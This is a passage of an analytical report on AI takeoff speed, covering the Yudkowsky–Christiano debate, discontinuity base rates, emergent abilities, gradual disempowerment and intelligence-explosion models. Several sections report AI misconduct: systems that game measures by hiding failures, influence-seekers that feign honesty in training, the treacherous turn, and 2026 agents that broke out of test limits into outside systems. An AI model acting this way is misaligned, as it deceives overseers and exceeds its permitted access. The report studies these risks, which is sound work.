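AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure is not the chance that AI will jump. In a separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 passed a stricter test, the rate would be four in 50, or 8%.

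The count also gives very different odds depending on the question. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because each one produced a lot of progress in very little time. The 2% is more relevant to whether AI will jump in the next two decades, while a figure nearer 14% is a better starting point for estimating whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump. Grace wrote that the results made her think jumps were more common than she had believed.

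A low base rate would mean little if general AI is especially likely to jump. AI Impacts considers this separately, and finds the arguments for it "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Its base rate also leaves out cases where a measure first rises above zero, such as the first aeroplane that could fly, which is one of Yudkowsky's favorite examples. Somebody who thinks general intelligence is either present or absent will say that these are the cases that matter.

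Grace lists several possible explanations for the jump in explosives. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time they realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction. AI has had large budgets for years, so the sudden funding of the bomb is now a poor comparison. The chain reaction is a better comparison, but only if AI research has a similar threshold, which the two sides disputed.

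AI Impacts tested Christiano's doubling rule on the economy as a whole, which gives another kind of base rate. It found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long.

For the older of these, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, AI Impacts had to estimate how fast output was growing beforehand. At the rate its figures imply, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, far longer than the 24,000 the rule allows. A later period was nearly an exception, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. It doesn't count because output had doubled in an earlier 1,200-year period, and because part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery from a fall between 1100 and 1300.

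Two exceptions are far too few to tell how likely another is. But if the estimates are right, Christiano's pattern does not always hold, even for changes as large and gradual as farming.

### Smooth predictions and sudden abilities

AI Impacts studied two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, apart from a result in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well at labelling photographs in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. But that trend consisted of just two years of contest results, so it is hard to say what anyone should have expected. The chess programs and AlexNet also each did a single task, while the argument about takeoff concerns AI that can do many.

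People soon disagreed about whether language models had improved smoothly. A common measure of a language model is perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely words. In a comment on Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 debate, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that people could not use perplexity to predict which abilities a model would have. In Gwern's view, OpenAI's researchers may have believed that larger models would be better, but in 2015 they could not have said how large a model had to be before it did anything interesting.

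Yudkowsky suspected "a shell game", in which people point to a smooth curve and then expect smoothness in some other quantity that matters more. Christiano answered that he would also predict the other quantities, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on any existing test. He asked Yudkowsky to name a better measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. The request is fair but doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, whose point was that nobody could yet measure how close an AI was to the abilities he feared.

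Researchers have also disagreed about whether language models gain abilities in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks that small models could hardly do and that larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers.

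Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers will therefore see almost no progress and then a rapid rise, even if the model's accuracy per digit improves steadily.

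Schaeffer and colleagues found that many sudden gains became gradual when they gave models partial credit. This makes the gains less mysterious and shows how people might have anticipated them. But strict scoring is often the right choice. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct. So the ability to produce usable sums does appear quickly, even if the underlying skill improves slowly.

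### An average and a single test

The record since then includes both kinds of curve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into one Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A September 2026 Epoch AI page on the trend gives 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which works out to about 16 points a year.

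By AI Impacts' method, this is nowhere near a large discontinuity. If the old rate was about eight points a year, each year since progress sped up in 2024 has brought nearly two years of progress at that rate, and no single model has come close to bringing ten years' worth. But the index covers only a few years, and its points have no fixed meaning outside it, so equal gains may not be equally useful.

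Scores on one recent test, ARC-AGI-3, show a very different pattern. The test consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, according to the foundation's page on that model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

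The 62.7% score is the one to compare with the earlier scores because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI. The difference comes from the harness, not from progress over time, and shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

Progress can be steady on average across many tests but abrupt on any one of them. Suppose there are twenty tests of increasing difficulty. AI takes six months to go from almost no marks to almost full marks on each test, and it starts improving on a new one every three months. Once this is under way, the average score rises by about five points every three months for years. But somebody who cares only about the fifteenth test sees no progress for more than three years, then a rise to almost full marks within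 six months.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores look less abrupt when converted into odds. A score of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, 30% is a bit under 1 to 2, and 62.7% is about 5 to 3. The odds multiplied by about 86 between March and July and by about four between July and September, so in both periods they grew by a factor of two and a half to three each month. With only three scores, from models made by two companies, the similar rates could be a coincidence. The scores are still a good example of what Yudkowsky complained about, because someone can find the smooth curve afterwards, but in March nobody could have told from a single score of 0.5% how soon AI would pass the test.

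Test design also exaggerates jumps. Designers who want a test to last choose tasks that existing AI fails, so the first scores are close to zero, and developers then have a public target to work on. An average over many tests has the opposite fault, since it could hide a sudden gain in one dangerous ability. The average is still the better guide to Christiano's question of whether AI will be widely useful before it is overwhelming. A single test comes closer to Yudkowsky's question of whether one system will abruptly become able to do something that people cannot survive, although solving an unfamiliar puzzle is very different from making a weapon.

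### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which would usually be the sixth under his rule for identifying it.

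The terms, including the time limits, came from an existing challenge to build an AI that could win gold. That challenge required developers to publish the AI before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this rule might stop a good enough AI from qualifying, so he forecast only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

Christiano set out the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with how he would react to the result. Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal should lead someone who had trusted them equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, that person should favor Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1, because Christiano had given that result a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano added in a footnote that neither had thought about the question carefully, so it would also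 be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs needed two to three days of computation. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs.

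Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's experimental model also scored 35, the minimum for gold. Three former medalists graded its work. The model used no outside tools and did not answer the sixth problem. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano agreed with that resolution. Yudkowsky had given the outcome a higher probability than Christiano had, though both had thought it unlikely.

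Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the 2025 results did not contradict Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. He had warned that gold would be a noisy test, since in some years a contestant can get it by solving four problems, and a program would have four chances at an easy set. Several readers expected a program to win gold with special methods for geometry and algebra. The 2025 models instead wrote proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's team said its methods were meant to be useful beyond mathematics, which makes the result more impressive than the forecast required.

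The gold medals revealed little about whether AI progress jumped just before July 2025. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, notes that general-purpose language models could already solve two of the six problems on a similar American contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medals are better evidence about progress since 2021, when both forecasters thought gold was unlikely.

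Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would be evidence that engineering effort mattered more than the slow, smooth effect of building larger models. That change would be justified only if gold were more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that is not, and it is hard to see why it would be. In the same post he wrote that the question provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems and there was hardly any trend to extend.

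The way OpenAI got its result doesn't clearly support either side. A team of three began a "mad dash" for the olympiad only a few months beforehand, which sounds like a small group making a sudden advance. But they worked inside a large company, with a general-purpose model and enough computing power to run it for hours.

Yudkowsky had first suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, and world output doubling over any four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first two either. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but found it hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended. The olympiad was the question they could agree to bet on, though not necessarily the one that best separated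 their views.

### Would a jump have come by now?

Yudkowsky's defenders reply more generally that the main argument for a hard takeoff covers only what happens once AI can do AI research, so smooth progress before that point is roughly what both sides should have expected. Astral Codex Ten describes Yudkowsky as believing that everything will grow at a steady rate "until we suddenly die", which looks the same as Christiano's view until that point.

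This is largely right about recursive self-improvement. Suppose someone thinks hard and continuous takeoffs are equally likely, and that there was an 80% chance of smooth progress up to now if a hard takeoff is coming and a 95% chance if a continuous one is. Seeing smooth progress should then lower their probability of a hard takeoff only from 50% to about 46%.

But some arguments for a hard takeoff did not depend on AI doing research. A missing insight, or a threshold of generality like the one that seems to separate people from chimpanzees, could have produced a jump at any time. Each year that thousands of researchers look for better methods and the general trend stays smooth, a jump of this kind becomes a little less likely. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for his side, so smooth progress has to count against it.

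The reply also gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because the two views then stop predicting the same curve.

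## Who changed their minds, and what changed in safety work?

Many safety researchers had moved towards expecting continuous takeoff before most of the evidence from language models arrived. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe: Christiano, Hanson, Ernest Davis (who had reviewed Bostrom's work), and two younger AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reported that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity.

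AI Impacts had picked these people for their optimism, so their agreement is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Hanson had been arguing against a local hard takeoff since 1998, so not all of them had changed their minds. He told AI Impacts that more people had distanced themselves from Yudkowsky's scenario over the years, and that he had not heard as many new reasons to start work on the problem early.

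*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

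This is probably the best count of the shift, but it is indirect. The scenario combines a single AI, a rapid rise and hostile goals, so people could lower their estimate because they came to doubt any one of these. The probabilities also had to add up to 100%. Suppose a researcher once considered only two scenarios, this one at 60% and deliberate misuse at 40%, then heard of a third that seemed as likely as misuse. If the first two keep their old ratio, the probability of the hostile superintelligence scenario falls to 43%, although the researcher's view of takeoff hasn't changed. The organizers gave a similar warning about the 69%.

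By 2020 the older scenario was no longer the default, but researchers still considered it one of several possibilities. The median probabilities for the five scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%. Researchers disagreed widely about every scenario, and each had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Shah's answers show how much estimates of AI risk could depend on whether takeoff is gradual. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that he put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at 90%. In the Alignment Newsletter, where he summarized four of the interviews, he named gradual takeoff as his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. If takeoff were discontinuous, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of this number than of his others.

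Together, these figures imply that he gave a discontinuous takeoff at most a one-in-seven chance, because 70% of one-seventh is 10%, his estimate of the total risk. Someone who accepted his 70% figure but gave a discontinuous takeoff a 50% chance would have to put the total risk at 35% or more.

Shah thought most of his specific reasons for optimism would be weak in a discontinuous takeoff. He expected people to see problems in advance and fix them, and he expected AI a few times more capable than people to think in concepts that people could still understand. He also thought companies had little reason to race, since going slightly faster would give a company slightly more power but slightly raise everyone's risk of extinction. Companies would have more reason to race if going slightly faster could win them control of the world.

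### Why did opinion move?

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" argued for continuous takeoff in 2018 and probably convinced some people. But the interviews don't suggest that researchers had carefully compared both sides. Shah said he had no clear picture of why people at MIRI still believed in a fast takeoff, and expected that understanding their reasons would move him towards their view. Christiano said that even people who had tried hard to understand MIRI's position mostly understood only one side or the other. Hanson said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had stopped engaging with their longest-standing critics once they had funding.

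Experience with deep learning offers another explanation. Gleave thought AI was advancing through greater computing power rather than fundamental insights. Researchers who trained neural networks in the 2010s could see them improve as they grew, but could also see them fail. Gleave pointed out that even programs with superhuman skill at games had surprising weaknesses. This didn't look much like the hard takeoff scenarios in which a seed AI rewrote its own code or the field lacked only one insight.

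The field also grew, so its average opinion could have changed without anyone changing their mind. If twenty people all expect a hard takeoff, and eighty newcomers join of whom twenty agree, the share falls from 100% to 40%. Shah was in the fifth year of his PhD in 2019, so he started it several years after the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate.

The arrival of new people cannot explain the survey's 69%, however, because respondents reported how their own estimates had changed. Some people did change their minds, although the survey cannot separate the effect of arguments from the effect of watching the technology develop. From the interviews, I think deep learning had the larger effect, but Bergal's observation complicates this.

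She noticed that the interviewees, most of them technical researchers, often gave reasons that were not very technical, such as the claim that AI advances through many small steps. She thought economists or sociologists might be better able to judge some of these claims.

Opinion did not move in only one direction, since Christiano himself later came to think a fast takeoff somewhat more likely.

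### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed another of the older assumptions, that advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. He expected companies to build many AI services instead, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources.

Some of those tasks are part of AI research, such as designing a network or testing a new model. As the services improve, they speed up the research that produces better services, so AI helps to improve AI across a whole industry without any system having to rewrite itself. If one of the services is the development of new services, the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do. Drexler's model therefore includes Good's feedback loop but not a seed AI, and it does not require progress to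 be slow.

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) separates two criticisms of the older arguments for AI risk, and someone could accept either without the other. Drexler and Shah doubted that AI would pursue one goal as hard as possible, while Hanson and Christiano disputed the older account of how fast its intelligence would grow.

The main problem with Drexler's model is that customers often want an agent. A person who needs a program written would rather hand over the whole job than coordinate thirty services. By 2026 the leading developers were building agents that could work on their own for hours, often in large groups. Many of these agents still did limited tasks for limited periods, as Drexler expected, but his model is less reassuring if developers profit more from systems that pursue longer-term goals with less supervision.

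### Failure without a jump

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how things could go wrong in a continuous takeoff. It has two parts, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade a voter by trying many messages and checking which ones succeed, but this method can't teach it to help the voter work out which candidate would be better for society, because nobody can score the answer.

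Suppose a city uses AI to run its police and judges the results by the number of complaints. At first complaints fall because the police do a better job. Later the AI finds that hiding failures and discouraging complaints lowers the number further. People notice and change the measure, and for a while these fixes work. But as the systems become too complicated for people to follow, people have to use AI for the fixes too, and they judge that AI by another simple measure.

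If companies, investors and legislators all go through the same process, human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

The second part concerns AI that seeks influence. Training tests huge numbers of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence for its own purposes will also score well, because performing well gets it more influence. If developers favour systems that seem honest and helpful, a clever enough influence-seeker will pass by appearing to be both.

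Christiano did not know how often training would produce AIs that seek influence. Many different goals would lead an AI to do so, which makes the problem more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have them.

Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful while they are weak. They become dangerous once society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they all failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. The collapse would be sudden even though no AI had abruptly become more capable.

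Christiano still thought a fast takeoff would make both problems worse. He expected that if it were fast enough, the same failures would happen inside one laboratory, which would look more like the older scenario.

Hanson objects that these are ordinary principal–agent problems, in which one person relies on another who knows more and has different interests, as a patient relies on a doctor. He said economists who study such problems tend to find that the losses are limited, even when the agent is smarter. Shah replied that this seemed "crazy" to him as a claim about perfectly rational agents, and that he and others had looked for papers supporting it but had not found many.

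Patients can usually change doctors, get a second opinion or go to court, which helps limit the harm a bad doctor can do. In Christiano's account, AI eventually runs the equivalents of both the other doctors and the court. Hanson's objection is persuasive as long as people keep some independent checks, but much less so once those checks are gone.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI can do almost all of this better or more cheaply, that need disappears.

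A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that does not, so even reluctant companies follow. People then earn less from work and make fewer of the economic decisions. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and AI can administer the state without their cooperation. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what they value and whom they trust. Although every step could look sensible to whoever takes it, each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because people with little economic power find it harder to win the political fights that might restore it.

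In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin asked why people would become poorer if they owned all the AI. The owners would receive the profits, whoever did the work. This is a strong reply to the idea that replacing workers must leave everyone destitute, but it assumes that ownership is widely shared and that governments keep enforcing it. Governments today protect retired people, who live on property and pensions, but retired people can vote and governments still depend on their children. Duvenaud argued that having a perfectly loyal AI would not solve the problem, since competition would still push everyone in the same direction.

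*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) raises the more general objection that gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happens and respond with AI's help. If an AI or a small group is about to seize power, by contrast, people may find out too late and will face powerful opponents. The essay adds that handing some decisions to well-behaved AI might increase people's control over events, given how badly human leaders often govern.

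In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. They also react to what they expect. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, and that the upheaval could itself be the most serious disruption.

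In 2019, Christiano had expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed, and that countries which slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. The harder question is therefore whether people who resist AI can avoid losing to people who do not. Kulveit's argument is strongest where competition is fierce and nobody can enforce an agreement, such as between rival armies. It is weaker where one government can bind every competitor with a rule, as with the licensing of doctors.

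### What continuity changes in practice

In 2001, Yudkowsky told designers to get AI right the first time, but Shah expected them to get some practice in a gradual takeoff, because he thought AI would fail in ways people could survive before it failed in ways they could not.

Experiments on existing AI are much more valuable if takeoff is continuous. Researchers can, for example, train a model to hide something, see whether their methods expose it, and repeat the test on each larger model. If a method gets steadily worse as models grow, researchers learn in advance that it may fail on later ones.

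Developers can also release models in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over about nine months while it watched for misuse. Releasing in stages limits the damage from an unexpected problem, as long as the problem appears soon after release and the next version is not too different.

Another possibility is to leave the hardest problems to AI. Shah suggested that people might only have to understand systems about ten times as intelligent as themselves, and could then use those systems to deal with much stronger ones. This depends on having the intermediate systems for long enough to get useful work from them. People would never have them if AI went from twice to ten thousand times human ability between one release and the next, which was Shah's example of a worrying jump.

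Governments benefit less reliably. Writing a law and training inspectors can take years, and a gradual takeoff might be over sooner than that.

The shift to continuous takeoff also affects views on when to work on safety. Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to join as the problems became concrete, so he saw early work mainly as a way to lay foundations for them. Hanson went further and thought perhaps a hundred people should pay attention for now. He worried that if thousands of enthusiasts predicted doom too early, the public would stop listening.

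All of this assumes that developers will repair what they find. Bergal thought this assumption was one of the main disagreements between the optimists and MIRI, whose researchers generally expected companies to patch over a failure and put the AI back into use. A reader of Shah's newsletter said machine learning had a culture of applying "random fixes until something looks like it works". Bergal suggested studying cases where technology companies corrected faults at the expense of short-term profits, which would be better evidence than impressions of the culture.

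Christiano pointed out that if developers promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one. People would then have little sense of how serious a large failure could be, and might be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company got beyond the limits of their tests and into the computer systems of outside organizations. Developers responded by pausing some training and tightening controls. After some of the training resumed, another incident led to a further pause.

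This partly supports Shah's side of the argument. Serious failures did come before catastrophic ones, people noticed them, and companies accepted costly delays. Anyone who predicted that developers would carry on regardless was wrong, at least at first. Outside researchers also examined some of what the agents had done, so other developers could learn from it.

But Shah had hoped that developers would remove the causes of failures, and the later incident suggests that the first remedies were incomplete. A pause gives people time to find a cause, but they may still miss it. We will not know whether the repairs last until more capable agents have worked under the new controls. Somebody detected these failures, so we cannot use them to estimate how many others an AI might have hidden.

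Even a careful staged release to the public would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened while developers were training and testing the agents. A developer that wants to learn safely from weaker systems has to contain them from the beginning.

### The positions that remain apart

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and so cannot reliably give it the goals they want. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

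A takeoff lasting hours would strengthen this argument but is not necessary for it. The argument depends more on the difference between AI that people could still stop and AI that they could not. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that safety methods tested on the first kind will work on the second, when nobody gets another try. This problem would remain even if AI gradually approached the point where people could not stop it.

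Someone who expects continuity can answer that an AI just short of the line should be very similar to one just past it. That is a good answer unless the AI has been waiting for its chance, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a fast takeoff altogether. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their reasoning. A better model has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt, and each of these stages can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

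Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

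Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to steer it. The incidents of 2026 count against this, since the agents affected outside organizations before any ordinary customer was involved. They could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better containment is the sort of remedy they favour. The first point stretches the word "deployment" a long way, but the second is reasonable.

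*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles earlier technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a more worrying version of this point, in which people lose control through the slow spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual deployment gives people repeated chances to refuse AI, but Kulveit and colleagues think competition puts those who refuse at a disadvantage each time.

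In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues that takeoff speed still explains most of the disagreement. A decade earlier, people mainly argued about when human-level AI would arrive. Now even many who are unworried expect it soon, but they think it will take a long time to transform the world. Cotra asks what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by the middle of 2028:

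| View | What happens to AI | What happens to physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, mostly through software | Centuries of progress follow within months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | Improvement also requires automated factories and other physical work | The world becomes unrecognizable within a few years, with visible signs beforehand |
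| No takeoff | AI makes research modestly faster, or only keeps it from slowing down | Progress continues at something like its old pace |

On this scale, the people who expect a "slow" takeoff are much closer to Yudkowsky than to those who expect none. Cotra points out that if takeoff is fast, a six-month lead in AI might bring a lead of centuries in weapons, which would probably be enough to dominate everyone else. Someone who expects a century of new technology within a year or two would find even one extra year to prepare extremely valuable, while someone who expects no takeoff would see a year's delay mostly as lost benefits.

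## Can progress be continuous and still explosive?

A takeoff without a sudden jump could still be over within a year. Since 2023, researchers have tried to estimate how likely this is by using models from economics to quantify each step of the loop that Good described.

Davidson (2023) presented an early model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's mental work to AI that could automate all of it. "Readily" meant that firms could profitably automate the work within a year if they prioritized it.

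In Davidson's model, an AI's capabilities depend on *effective compute*, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers can increase effective compute by spending more, buying chips that provide more computing power per dollar, or finding better algorithms. These gains multiply, so spending ten times as much on chips that provide five times the computing power per dollar, and using algorithms that are twice as efficient, gives a hundred times the effective compute.

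He guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. The evidence for this was thin. A comparison of brain sizes suggested a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000. He then estimated how long developers would need to cover the distance:

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
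| More detailed model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI doing a growing share | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The runs varied widely around the median. A tenth took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

None of these runs needed a jump, because capability always rose smoothly with effective compute. In a post about a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that a takeoff with no discontinuity would last less than a year. One of his reasons was that companies usually have to reorganize a job before they can automate part of it, and reorganizing can take decades. AI that could take over a fifth of the work without much reorganization might therefore be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

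The model cannot test whether a missing insight might cause a jump, because Davidson assumed that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI even with the ideas of 2020. It does show that rejecting jumps does not rule out a takeoff measured in months.

### The growth equation

The loop at the center of such models can be reduced to one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here *A* is capability, *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* determines how strongly today's capability speeds up further progress. Shulman's 2008 argument about emulations used a similar rule. Ord calls the exponent *r*, but this report uses *p* because other researchers use *r* for a different quantity.

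Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.69 a year:

| Time | p = 0.6 | p = 1 | p = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 3 years | 4.5 | 8 | 81 |
| 3½ years | 5.4 | 11 | 4,700 |

When *p* is 1, capability doubles every year. When *p* is 1.4, the first doubling takes about ten and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before it. Capability passes 1,000 times its starting level after 3.4 years and would become infinite after about 3.6. For the first year, the two curves are hard to tell apart.

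The explosive curve is still continuous, but it gives people less and less time to learn from weaker systems. At the start, they have had almost a year with a system half as good as the current one, but by the tenth doubling they have had only 26 days.

Yudkowsky's series of doublings, which took two years, then one year, then six months, corresponds to a *p* of 2. Ord traces the series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, before the debate on the Extropians list.

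Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Something would stop the growth first, just as a growing population eventually runs short of food. But the equation could still be roughly right while capability rose by a factor of thousands, and people might not survive long enough to see the growth stop.

### Returns to research effort

To use the equation, researchers need an estimate of *p*. They usually start with two simpler quantities: how much extra research work helps, written λ, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find, written β. If *E* is the amount of research work, then

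dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the research the same chips can do. *E* then grows in proportion to *A*, so *p* equals 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The ratio λ/β, which most of these researchers call *r*, or the *returns to research effort*, also has its threshold at 1. Roughly speaking, *r* is the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, effort needs to double only once for every two doublings of software to keep progress steady. With fully automated research, every doubling of software would also double effort. That is twice as many doublings of effort as steady progress requires, so progress would speed up. If *r* is ½, it would be half as many as required, and progress would slow down.

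Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

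Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *p* is 1.39. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software now doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, while Davidson had cautiously assumed two and a half years. At a *p* of 1.39, the second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

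This calculation leaves out any immediate boost from replacing thousands of human researchers with many more AI ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current systems. But the calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows research.

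The evidence on *r* is weak. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing power, which would make *r* look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make *r* look too low.

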